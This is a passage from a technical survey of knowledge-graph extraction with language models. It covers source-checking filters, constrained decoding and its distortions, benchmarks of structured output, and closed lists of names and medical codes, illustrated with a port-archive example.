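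In a quotation check, a program searches the document for the words that the model gives as evidence. If the program then looks only for the subject and object in the quotation, it accepts the unsupported claim about the Halden company's seat. Requiring the relation's exact wording as well makes it reject supported triples, because texts seldom use an ontology's wording. For example, the page on Anna Keller says she is "a clerk at" the company, not that she "works for" it.

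An entailment test can tell these two triples apart. A program turns each triple into a sentence, such as "Halden Shipping Company has its seat in Port Ellis". A model trained on pairs of sentences then estimates how likely the passage is to imply this sentence, contradict it or do neither. The passage implies the triple about Keller's employment but neither implies nor contradicts the one about the company's seat, so the program should keep the employment triple and reject the other.

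The estimate can be wrong, and the program needs a threshold to turn it into a decision. Dalal and McGinty accept a triple if the probability of entailment is at least 0.7. In their example, the sentence "Urban farming increases diversity" scores 0.82 for the triple (urban agriculture, benefits, biodiversity). But "diversity" could also mean a diversity of crops, jobs or people. The words are similar enough for the triple to pass, although the sentence alone does not show which meaning is intended.

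The pipeline asks for triples in several ways and keeps those that recur. If two prompts each produced a particular false triple 10% of the time, independently, both would produce it only 1% of the time. But prompts to the same model are not independent. If the only town on a page is the most likely completion for one prompt, it probably is for the next one too. Requiring agreement between prompts therefore filters out random errors better than plausible guesses.

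Tiwari, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction from Text*, combine agreement, quotation and name matching. Llama 3 8B answers three kinds of prompt. One builds up sets of triples step by step and drops sets with low scores. Another includes each relation's domain and range and asks for exact quotations. The third is a looser prompt for plain triples. Each triple then has three chances to enter the graph:

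1. At least two prompts produced it, and its subject and object closely match words in the text.
2. It comes with a quotation that contains its subject, relation and object.
3. Its subject and object roughly match words in the text. The overlap between the whole triple and the text also counts, but only for a tenth of the score.

Only the second rule requires the relation to be in the text, and a triple that fails it can still pass the third. If two prompts both returned (Halden Shipping Company, has its seat in, Port Ellis), the first rule would accept it at once. The filters can remove names that are missing from the sentence, but they do little to remove invented relations between names that appear in it.

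### What the source checks removed

*PERSEUS* (Dalal and McGinty, 2026) compares a full source check with direct extraction by the same model, without a fixed ontology in either case. For each triple, the program retrieves the three sentences that best match it, by shared words and by similarity of meaning. It then looks for the subject and object in each sentence and runs the entailment test. If a sentence alone does not convincingly support the triple, the program adds the retrieved sentence before it and tests again, which can help when the subject is a pronoun. The results on CaRB were as follows.

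| | Direct extraction | With source check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct triples | 2,232 | 1,722 |
| Wrong triples | 1,229 | 558 |
| Reference triples missed | 777 | 1,287 |
| Precision | 64.5% | 75.5% |
| Recall | 74.2% | 57.2% |
| F1 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The check removed 54.6% of the wrong triples (671), but also 22.8% of the correct ones (510). A historian who wants to trust each link might accept that loss, but one searching for every mention of a missing person would not. Triples counted as wrong if they did not match CaRB's reference list, so some of the 671 may have been supported by their sentences.

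Dalal and McGinty's significance test shows that the loss in recall is significant, but they use it to support the gain in precision. Its table counts which of the 3,009 reference triples each version found. Direct extraction found 661 that the checked version missed, and the checked version found 151 that direct extraction missed. The gain in precision is also far too large to be chance, given the number of triples. The 151 extra finds are odd because a filter can only remove triples. Perhaps the two versions used separate extraction runs, or removing one triple allowed CaRB's scoring to match another.

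It is also unclear how much the entailment test contributed. In the algorithm as published in 2026, a triple gets a confidence of 0.95 whenever its subject and object occur in the same sentence, and the program keeps the higher of this score and the entailment score. The entailment test can therefore admit a triple that fails the word match, but it can't reject one that passes, so the program would accept the false claim about the Halden company's seat. Dalal and McGinty acknowledge that the word match can accept unrelated pairs, and plan experiments that switch off one component at a time.

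Their 2025 paper on Echo-LLM, an earlier version of the system, reports the same counts on CaRB but describes a stricter rule, under which a triple must pass both tests. It attributes 65% of the rejections to the word match, 30% to the entailment test and 5% to retrieval, which fits the stricter rule better. Under that rule, the entailment test would have removed many triples that had passed the word match, whereas under the 2026 rule most of the benefit would have come from checking names.

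Tiwari and colleagues did test their system with components switched off. They used the two parts of *Text2KGBench*, one with sentences based on DBpedia facts and one with sentences matched to Wikidata facts. The table gives F1 against the reference triples and the shares of subjects and objects that string matching did not find in the sentence.

| Prompts used | Source check | DBpedia: F1 | Subject missing | Object missing | Wikidata: F1 | Subject missing | Object missing |
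|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and range rules | no | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Step-by-step | no | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Step-by-step and loose | no | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| All three | no | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| All three | yes | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The source check had its clearest effect on objects in the Wikidata part, where the share missing from the sentence fell from 15% to 5%. In the DBpedia part it fell only from 18% to 16%. The share of missing subjects rose in both parts. Since the filters can't add triples, they must have removed a larger share of the triples whose subjects were in the sentence than of those whose subjects were not. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the rise to the third filter, which accepts approximate matches for subjects.

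The gain in F1 is smaller than it first appears, because much of it came from the filters removing errors introduced by the weakest prompt. In the DBpedia part, the source check raised the combination of all three prompts from 0.64 to 0.69, but leaving out the prompt with the domain and range rules gave 0.68 without any check. In the Wikidata part, the step-by-step prompt alone matched the full system.

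That prompt sets out the ontology's rules most fully, but on its own it had by far the lowest F1. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that schema constraints are not enough without a check afterwards. They may be right, but the comparison isn't like for like, because the prompt ran on the original Llama model while the other two used a version the researchers had trained on sentences and triples from the benchmark. That training also taught the model the ontology's relations, so no row represents a run without an ontology.

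The gains over older systems also do not show the effect of the ontology alone. Tiwari and colleagues attribute their largest improvements to the ontology, but two of the systems they compare with, Vicuna and Alpaca-LoRA, also had it in their prompts. The newer model, its training on the benchmark and the three prompts are all possible explanations.

### Schema guards and source checks compared

Enforcing the ontology on the six triples from the port archive would remove a supported triple and keep three unsupported ones. A perfect source check would keep the supported triple and remove those three. It would also keep the wrong town for the dockers' meeting, because the reporter's error is in the source.

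Real source checks are far from perfect. On CaRB, PERSEUS removed 54.6% of the wrong triples and 22.8% of the correct ones. We can use the formula from the previous section to roughly estimate the effect on a database with 10% wrong facts. At the PERSEUS rates, the share of wrong facts would fall to 6.1%, and about four correct facts would be lost for each wrong one removed. At the rates in the UniProt study, the share would fall to 9.8% with the full curated ontology and 7.3% with the model judge.

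These figures come from different tasks, with different definitions of a wrong fact, so their exact ranking means little. A more reliable difference is that only the source check compares the triple with the passage. Checking a type constraint is much faster, however, because a program can look up a relation's domain and range almost instantly. Echo-LLM took about 11 minutes to process 35 short abstracts on a laptop, and 80% of that time went to retrieval and verification, or roughly 15 seconds per abstract.

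Several systems use both an ontology and a source check, but few experiments separate their effects. Tiwari and colleagues isolated the effect of the source check but not that of the ontology. Loconte and colleagues gave the source passage to the model that repairs ontology violations, but did not test the repairs without the passage.

GRID puts the ontology in the prompt and trains the model to recognize which triples a text supports. To build the training data, Huang and colleagues had a model extract triples along with the exact words supporting each one, then delete security content that the triples did not cover. They used the edited articles to make multiple-choice questions about which triples the text supports. Some wrong options join a subject and object that both appear in the article by a relation the article does not support, the same kind of error as the one about the Halden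 company's seat. A second kind of exercise rewarded the model for writing out triples that matched the reference graph.

With the ontology unchanged, training on both kinds of exercise raised GRID's average precision from 74.0% to 84.6% and its recall from 27.2% to 64.9%. Training on the multiple-choice questions alone lowered precision slightly, to 72.0%, and raised recall only to 33.7%. Practice in recognising unsupported triples was therefore not enough to make the model write fewer of them; it also had to practise writing supported ones.

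## Enforcing a schema during generation

In most of the extraction experiments above, the model received the ontology only as text in the prompt, so its output could still break the ontology's rules. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking tokens that would violate the schema, as described earlier. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer it for JSON schemas.

### How a program blocks tokens

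First, a program compiles the schema into a form it can consult at every step. The open-source tool Outlines turns a JSON schema into a finite-state machine, a map of the possible positions in a record and the moves allowed from each. Another tool, XGrammar, compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid records from smaller parts.

Generation then repeats four steps, which *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes in general form:

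1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
2. A parser reads the output so far and returns the tokens that can still lead to a valid record.
3. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. The program picks one of the remaining tokens and adds it to the output.

If P(t) is the model's probability for a permitted token t, then

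probability of t after blocking = P(t) / (sum of P over all permitted tokens)

The page matters here only through P. Blocking adds information about the schema, but none about the page.

According to a page in the port archive, the Harbour Board turned down Anna Keller's application for a post. Suppose the JSON schema requires a subject, an object and a relation, in that order, and limits the relation to the ontology's five phrases. The model has already written "Anna Keller" and "Harbour Board". To keep the example short, each relation counts as a single token, and the probabilities are made up.

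| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted | After blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| applied to | 0.80 | no | 0 |
| was rejected by | 0.12 | no | 0 |
| works for | 0.05 | yes | 0.625 |
| took part in | 0.02 | yes | 0.25 |
| the other three relations | 0.01 | yes | 0.125 |

The model gives 92% of its probability to two phrases that the page supports, but the program blocks both. The permitted relations share the remaining 8%. Rescaling these probabilities to total 100% raises "works for" from 5% to 5/8, or 62.5%. The most likely result is (Anna Keller, works for, Harbour Board), which is false. The model can no longer drop the triple, because the record already has a subject and an object and needs a relation.

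A stricter schema would make this worse. If the program also enforced each relation's domain and range, "works for" would be the only relation left that joins a person to an organisation, so its probability would be 1.

The same mechanism can also correct an output. If a model is about to write the price 4.98 in quotation marks but the schema requires a number, the program blocks the quotation mark, and the model will probably write 4.98 without it. Blocking can therefore help only if the schema permits the right answer.

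### Why masking distorts the model's choices

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that constrained decoding produces outputs at different frequencies than asking the model many times and keeping only the valid answers. Blocking tokens one at a time, also known as masking, can make an output common that the model would otherwise hardly ever write.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of a grammar that accepts 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings of zeros and ones that start with 1. If a model assigns every string the same probability, 00000 should have a probability of 1/17 among the valid strings. With masking, its probability is 1/2, because the model starts with 0 half the time and the program then blocks everything except more zeros.

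Park and colleagues also tried the grammar on a real model, Mixtral-8x7B, with a prompt that asked for a binary string ending in 1. About 90% of the model's strings ended in 1 without constraints, but only 30% did with masking. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and whenever it started with 0, the grammar forced it to produce 00000, which does not end in 1.

To get the right shares, a program would have to look ahead. Let c(t) be the probability that the model, writing freely after token t, would end up with a valid output. The correct probability is then

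P(t) × c(t) / (sum of P(u) × c(u) over all tokens u)

Masking replaces c(t) with 1 whenever some valid ending exists, however unlikely, and with 0 otherwise.

This can also happen with relations. Suppose another page in the port archive shows Keller taking dictation at the Halden Shipping Company. The model starts the relation with "took" with probability 0.6, nearly always to write "took dictation at", and with "works" with probability 0.3, to write "works for". The remaining 0.1 goes to words that no permitted relation starts with. The program allows "took", because "took part in" and "took place in" are permitted, but then blocks "dictation". As a result, two thirds of the outputs give a wrong relation, and one third gives "works for". If the model would have continued "took" with "part" or "place" only 5% of the time, the correct share for "works for" is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05), or 91%.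 A program that always picks the most likely token would choose "took" and get this triple wrong every time.

Looking ahead would largely fix this example, but not the Harbour Board one. Each relation there is a single token, so c is 1 for the permitted relations and 0 for the others, and masking already gives exactly the model's own distribution over the valid answers. "Works for" is still the most likely answer because the schema has no relation for an unsuccessful application.

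Computing c exactly is impractical for a large model, so Park and colleagues propose an algorithm that estimates it from earlier samples. The estimates converge on the correct shares, though often slowly. They tested the algorithm with Mistral-7B on programming problems, drawing 2,000 samples for each. The algorithm produced correct programs 38% more often than masking on one family of problems and 73% less often on another. On one problem it returned 1,588 correct samples, compared with 12 for masking, and on another it returned 69, compared with 363. Following the model's distribution more closely helps only if the model assigns a high probability to the right answer.

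*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model to fit the grammar. The training rewards an output if a second, unchanged model assigns high probability both to the output given the input and to the input given the output. This improved the results of masking by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes, so an untrained model under a mask was evidently performing well below what it could achieve within the same grammar.

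### Valid records and correct values

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested how often valid records contain the right values. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a JSON schema, and compared the resulting records with human-written reference answers. The sources were 5,000 sets of Wikipedia paragraphs, 209 scanned documents and 115 meetings. The models received the scans and meetings as transcripts, so the results did not depend on how well they processed images or audio.

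Validity is the share of outputs that obey the schema, and value accuracy is the share of reference fields for which the model gives exactly the same value. In the combined results, every model had a validity above 84%, but the highest value accuracy was 80.4%, from GLM-4.7. GPT-5.4 had the highest validity, at 99.3%, and a value accuracy of 79.8%. The best value accuracy was 83.0% on the Wikipedia paragraphs, 67.2% on the scanned documents and 23.7% on the meetings.

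For one meeting about a product for people aged "15 to 35 years", a model recorded "25 to 35", an error that no schema check could catch. But exact matching also counts harmless differences as errors. "United States" scores zero if the reference has "American", and so does a correct list in a different order. Giving credit for shared words raised the best result on meetings from 23.7% to 46.4%. The models also ran with their reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so current models in normal use may do better.

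Singh and colleagues have a commercial interest in the ranking because they sell one of the tested models, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth. That interest matters less for the gap between validity and value accuracy, because the gap appeared in every model.

In the main test, the schema appeared only in the prompt. For three models, the researchers also had the provider enforce it on the 115 meetings. The last column of the table divides value accuracy by validity, because a record that breaks the schema scores zero on every value.

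| Model | Validity: prompt only → enforced | Value accuracy: prompt only → enforced | Value accuracy within valid records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

Enforcement changed value accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.3 points, almost entirely because the number of valid records changed. Values within the valid records were about as accurate as before. For the two Gemini models, enforcement made more of the output usable but did not improve extraction from the meetings.

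GPT-5.4's valid records fell from about 100 to 93, even though enforcement is supposed to guarantee validity. According to OpenAI's guide, the guarantee does not hold if the model refuses a request or reaches the limit on output length before completing the record. Singh and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens per answer, so some records may have been cut off.

### Gains in small models

The case for enforcement is stronger for small models, which break schemas more often. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting the items from a receipt. Each model answered first without constraints, then with Outlines and then with XGrammar, two tools that enforce a schema during generation. Content accuracy is the average score, from 0 to 1, for correct values.

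| Model | Validity, free | Validity, enforced | Content accuracy, free | With Outlines | With XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.929 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

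The clearest of these large gains came from correcting value types. On the receipt task, Qwen3 0.6B and Phi-4-mini wrote prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks or with a dollar sign, where the schema required a number. Enforcement raised their content accuracy from 0 to 1. XGrammar enforced the schema with almost no delay, taking 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare it, while Outlines took between 2 and 5 seconds on average.

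Enforcing the schema probably raised accuracy by making values usable that the models already had right but had written in the wrong form. With XGrammar, both Llama models went from 11 valid tasks to 14, and their content accuracy rose by about 0.214, which is 3/14. Qwen3 0.6B and Phi-4-mini each gained one valid task and about 1/14 in accuracy. These gains are what we would expect if an invalid answer scored zero, a repaired one scored full marks, and average accuracy on the other tasks stayed the same. Only six of the 14 tasks came with expected values. Enforcement helps anyone filling a database, but these gains don't mean that the models invented less.

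Enforcing the schema did not prevent every error. One task required two actions, a web search and an email. Qwen3 0.6B produced only the search, with or without enforcement, because the schema accepted a single action as valid. With XGrammar, Llama 3.2 1B produced both and scored full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", a result Chavan calls a "hollow rescue".

### Large schemas

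Enforcement can also reduce the number of valid records when a schema is large. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on 35 PDF documents, including credit agreements, research papers and company filings, with schemas of 12 to 369 fields. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of 210 attempts (51%) produced a valid record. In a repeat of the test with each provider's enforcement, the number fell to 77 (37%).

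Most of the fall came from the résumé schema, which all three providers rejected because they support only part of the JSON schema standard. The models had produced 26 valid records when the same schema was in the prompt. Without résumés, the total fell only from 81 to 77 of 168, because large changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. The table gives the share of fields that the models filled in correctly, counting all fields of an invalid record as wrong.

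| Model | Credit agreements: prompt only → enforced | Research papers: prompt only → enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% → 83.8% | 47.9% → 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.6% → 88.5% | 5.2% → 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8% → 83.1% | 6.2% → 51.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.9% → 70.0% | 0% → 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% → 0% | 49.0% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% → 0% | 16.7% → 0% |

Enforcement helped the two GPT models a great deal on research papers. When the schema was only in the prompt, all of their failures in the benchmark were empty responses. Enforcement left the Claude models with no valid records for the same papers, and they produced valid records only for sports results. Ferguson and colleagues note that Anthropic rejects schemas above a certain complexity. Claude scored zero on credit agreements because those documents exceeded its limit of 100 pages, not because of the schema.

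GPT-5's drop on credit agreements is harder to explain. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that keeping to a grammar over thousands of tokens may compete with attention to the document. A simpler possible explanation is that two of GPT-5's ten records were unusable. Each record had 13 fields, so losing two would roughly account for the 22-field drop.

The paper also points out that a model with the schema only in its prompt can skip a section it can't handle, while enforcement makes it write every required field, even if it runs out of space. With the largest schema, which has 369 fields for company filings, neither mode produced a valid record.

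Constrained decoding tools also reject schemas outside this benchmark. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* tested 9,558 real-world JSON schemas and found that popular constrained decoding tools covered as few as half of them. Letting the model write freely, checking the result and sending any errors back for another attempt covered 95%, and usually took one to three extra seconds. A pipeline can therefore often get conforming output without blocking any tokens.

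### Does a fixed format harm reasoning?

In 2024 a dispute began over whether strict formats make models worse at reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested small and mid-sized models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. It compared free text with several degrees of restriction, from a request for JSON in the prompt to "JSON mode", a setting that ensures valid JSON but does not enforce a particular schema. Stricter formats generally lowered scores on arithmetic word problems and similar puzzles. JSON mode did as well as free text or better on classification tasks, where the model picks an answer from a list, and it clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose among 49 diagnoses.

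One cause was the order of the fields. When the task was to give the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it had to answer before generating any reasoning.

In *Say What You Mean*, a reply for .txt, the company behind Outlines, Kurt argued that the comparison was unfair. The prompts for free text and JSON mode differed, and one JSON prompt told the model to "use the tool" without describing a tool or schema or mentioning JSON. Tam and colleagues had also used a second language model to extract the final answers from the text. In one set of free-text answers, 57% were scored correct when this model extracted them, but only 35% when a simple strict pattern did. A pipeline without the second model would have lost those 22 percentage points.

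Kurt reran the three puzzles on Llama 3 8B with better prompts and an enforced structure that let the model reason before answering. Tam and colleagues had tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's enforced schemas. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in both tests.

| Task | GPT-4o mini: free text | JSON mode | Enforced schema | Llama 3 8B (Kurt): free text | Enforced structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
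| Arithmetic word problems | 94.6 | 87.0 | 91.7 | 77 | 78 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 82.9 | 76.4 | 81.8 | 41 | 44 |
| Joining last letters | 83.1 | 76.0 | 86.1 | 73 | 77 |

When the schema is actually enforced, most of the harm disappears in both columns. Kurt concludes that structured generation improves performance, but these results are not strong enough to show this. The last-letter task has only 150 questions, so a four-point difference is six answers and could be due to chance. For GPT-4o mini, scores vary more between prompt wordings than between free text and the enforced schema.

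Later results are also mixed. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) tested 11 models on several benchmarks. Base models, which have only been trained to continue text, often did better under constraints. Models further trained to follow instructions often did worse when they had to write an answer, but their classification performance stayed about the same. Schall and de Melo found that constraints push these models from their most likely wording to less likely alternatives, as in the Harbour Board example. Adding more worked examples to the prompt helped.

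The largest losses appear in very small models. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems each. The models were either prompted for JSON or held to an enforced schema with a field for the answer but none for reasoning.

| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid records | 61.5% | 100% |
| Correct answers, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
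| Correct answers in a usable record | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answers in a valid record | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The models produced almost as many usable correct answers with enforcement as without it. A pipeline would have rejected over a third of the records generated without enforcement as malformed, which would at least have made those failures detectable, but it would have accepted every record generated with enforcement, even though nearly nine in ten were wrong.

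Ray's problems mostly require some reasoning, which extraction often does not, but one further test was closer to extraction. Qwen2.5 1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid in both modes, but 91.5% were correct with JSON requested in the prompt and only 48.0% with the schema enforced. All 104 failures under enforcement had the wrong duration. In one, the request was for a 30-minute meeting and the model entered 180 minutes, although it only had to copy the number. Ray does not explain why this happened. The test shows that enforcement can corrupt a stated value, but not how often it does, since the test used only one model and one schema.

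Enforcement helped one of Ray's three models, SmolLM2, give more correct answers, because it handled JSON badly on its own. In a smaller trial with four models, the best method was to let the model solve the problem first and then put the answer into the schema. This gave 40.7% correct answers, compared with 26.8% when the model wrote directly into the schema. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose a similar method, in which the model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token that switches the constraint on.

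Together, the results suggest that a format does the most harm when it leaves a model no room to reason before it answers. Developers can usually avoid this by putting a reasoning field first, since OpenAI's system writes the fields in schema order. A capable model should lose little when a page states a fact outright, such as Keller's employer, because extracting it takes little reasoning.

### Why accuracy is not a measure of fabrication

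None of these experiments counts fabricated facts. Nearly all of their questions have an answer that the model can find or work out. Singh and colleagues say they switched reasoning off because the correct values are already in the text. A value marked wrong may be an invention, a misreading, an arithmetic error or the right answer written differently.

The tests also leave out cases where the schema asks for information that the text does not contain, which is when a model is most likely to invent something. Suppose 100 pages in the port archive each describe a company, and 60 of them give its address. Two models each get 54 of the 60 addresses right. On the other 40 pages, one leaves the field empty and the other always fills in a likely town. A benchmark of only the 60 answerable pages would score both models at 90%, even though the second model's database would contain 40 fabricated addresses.

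Ferguson and colleagues count a value where the reference has none as a hallucination, and a missing value as an omission. But their main results combine both errors in a single pass rate, so they don't show whether the models invented more or fewer values with enforcement than without it.

OpenAI acknowledges in its guide that structured outputs "can still contain mistakes". It also warns that the model always tries to follow the schema, which "can result in hallucinations" when the input is unrelated to the schema. For such cases, OpenAI advises developers to tell the model in the prompt to return empty values or a set sentence. This works only if the schema permits the empty value or sentence, because the program would otherwise block it.

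## Closed lists of names and identifiers

So far, most of the schemas have fixed types and relations but let the model write any name. A closed list removes that freedom by permitting only listed values, which can be single names or whole facts. Together with type constraints, this gives three strengths of guard:

| What the guard fixes | What it makes impossible | What the model can still write |
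|---|---|---|
| Types | A triple in which a place employs someone | A company that never existed, with its seat in Port Ellis |
| Names | A company that is not on the list | (Halden Shipping Company, has its seat in, Port Ellis) |
| Whole facts | Any triple that is not already in the database | A stored triple that is false, out of date or irrelevant |

For the Lonquén texts, type constraints alone permit an unlimited number of triples, because they don't limit the names. Adding a list of the expert's 121 entities cuts this to the 4,706 triples counted earlier, and a list of whole facts would permit only about 242. A model restricted to the list of whole facts could not add anything to the database, so such a list suits question answering but not extraction.

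### A tree of permitted names

The extraction system *GenIE* limits a model to 5,891,959 entity names, all titles of English Wikipedia articles, and 857 relation names. These could form about 3 × 10¹⁶ triples, far too many to store, so *GenIE* stores only the names, using prefix trees in which names that begin the same way share a branch. The trees take up about 200 megabytes.

Suppose that the list for the port archive has four names: Port Ellis, Port Ellis Harbour Board, Port Elgin and Halden Shipping Company. If each word counts as one token, the model writes a name as follows:

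1. The tree starts with two branches, "Port" and "Halden", so the program blocks every other word. The model picks "Port".
2. Only "Ellis" and "Elgin" can follow "Port". The model picks "Ellis".
3. After "Port Ellis", the model can either continue with "Harbour" or end the name. It ends the name, and the object is Port Ellis.

If the page is about a town called Port Elliston, which is not on the list, a model that has written "Port" can only finish with one of the three listed names. The same happens with relations. In an example from *CPTuning* (2025), only "birth" or "death" can follow "person country of", so a model that has written those words cannot correctly label a sentence about the country where someone lived.

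GenIE reduces the risk of such dead ends by following several candidate outputs at once and keeping the most probable ones. It has one tree for entities and another for relations, and switches between them as the model moves from subject to relation to object. Neither tree restricts the types of subject and object a relation can take, so (Port Ellis, works for, Anna Keller) would pass if all three names were listed.

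Josifoski, De Cao and colleagues also ran GenIE without the constraint. On REBEL, their test set with the larger list of relations, precision was 68.0% with the constraint and 65.3% without it, and recall was 69.9% with it and 67.1% without it. These figures imply that the model returned about 103 triples per 100 reference triples in both runs, of which about 33 were wrong with the constraint and 36 without it. The constraint therefore seems to have corrected some wrong triples, perhaps by repairing names that were almost right. Nearly a third of the triples were still wrong with the constraint on, even though every name in them was real.

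Training made a much larger difference than the constraint. With the constraint on, a model trained only on REBEL had a precision of 28.0% on another test set, Wiki-NRE, while one also trained on examples from Wiki-NRE reached 91.4%.

GenIE's list of entities dates from August 2019 and leaves out anyone without an English Wikipedia article, so Anna Keller, a clerk in a port town, would not be on it. GenIE could either omit her or attribute her job to someone on the list.

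### Looking names up after extraction

A pipeline can also let the model write names freely and look them up afterwards. *Structured prompt interrogation and recursive extraction of semantics (SPIRES)* (Caufield, Hegde and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that does this for biomedical terms and recipes, available in the software package OntoGPT. Given the line "garlic powder (2 tablespoons)", the model fills in a template with a food and an amount. A program then searches a food ontology for "garlic powder" and attaches the identifier FOODON:03301844, so the model never has to produce it.

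The researchers tested this step by drawing 100 random terms from each of several ontologies and asking for their identifiers. The table shows how many identifiers were correct for the Gene Ontology, which describes what genes do, and for MONDO, which lists diseases.

| Terms | GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | GPT-3.5 Turbo with lookup | GPT-4 Turbo alone | GPT-4 Turbo with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 3 | 98 | refused to answer | 97 |
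| MONDO | at most 1 | 97 | at most 1 | 18 |

On its own, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an identifier for each of 100 Gene Ontology terms, and 97 were wrong. The score does not separate identifiers that don't exist from real ones that belong to another term. Both kinds of error are possible. For a list of mouse anatomy terms, for example, the model repeatedly gave identifiers from an ontology of human anatomy. With lookup, it gave the correct identifier for all 100 mouse terms.

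This test is a best case for lookup because the input was the official name of each term, but the model still had to pass the name on unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo's low score on MONDO may come partly from shortened names. For example, the program received "skin damage" instead of "UV-induced skin damage, susceptibility to". A search for the shorter name can return a real identifier for the wrong condition.

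Extraction from real text was much less accurate. On 500 abstracts about chemicals that cause diseases, precision ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, depending on the model and on whether the program split up the text. Some apparent errors were correct facts missing from the reference list, but others were not in the abstract. In one title, swelling in two patients was related to an ACE inhibitor (a type of blood-pressure drug), but the model recorded that lisinopril causes such swelling. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, and other publications support the link, but the title does not name the drug. Lisinopril and the swelling both have valid identifiers, so a lookup cannot detect the addition.

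One advantage of a lookup over a prefix tree is that people can see the names that have no match, which a prefix tree would have blocked. In the recipe example, the food ontology has no term for a chopped onion, so the program keeps a placeholder and marks it as unmatched. A person can then decide whether the model invented the name or the ontology is incomplete.

In other cases the search returns several candidates, and the program has to choose one. In *ONTOKG*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this choice on 12,323 names, using descriptions based on Wikidata. The program chose a real but wrong entry for 8.4% of names with fewer than five candidates, 14.6% with five to nine, and 17.2% with ten to nineteen. With twenty or more, it was wrong 24% of the time, but that group had only 25 names.

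A type constraint can catch some links to the wrong entry. Two widely used test sets link the name in the headline "CRAWLEY FORCED TO SIT AND WAIT" to the English town of Crawley, although it refers to the cricketer John Crawley. Li and colleagues found the mistake because the test sets label the name as a person and Wikidata lists the town as a place. The same check would have missed a link to a different cricketer called Crawley.

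### Medical codes

Medical coding makes it easy to tell invented codes from wrongly chosen ones, because an official list shows whether a code exists. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) states the difference formally for ICD-10, a standard list of diagnoses. Its program rejects every code that isn't on the list, so it can guarantee that no invented code gets through, but not that the patient has the condition.

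*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error for SNOMED CT, a much more detailed list of medical terms. The researchers gave three models hospital discharge summaries with the relevant phrases already marked, and the models had to supply each code from memory. The second column of figures can be calculated from the other two.

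| Model | Invented codes | Real but wrong codes | Correct codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 55.9% | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 41.1% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 41.8% | 38.8% |

Invented codes made up only a fifth to a third of the errors. Deleting all of them would still leave 65% of GPT-5.2's codes wrong, 52% of Sonnet's and 48% of Opus's.

The share of wrong codes is probably too high, because a code slightly broader or narrower than the reference counts as an error. Many of the reference codes came from a commercial product made by the researchers' company, and another language model filtered out doubtful ones. The researchers acknowledge that this favours their product. The figures for invented codes avoid both problems because they depend only on the official list.

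In another test, the models found the phrases themselves. Without a list, they invented 11% to 18% of their codes. When a program supplied the five SNOMED terms closest in meaning to each phrase, GPT-5.2 invented no codes and each of the two Claude models invented one. The Claude models could still do so because the program only added the candidates to the prompt and didn't block other answers.

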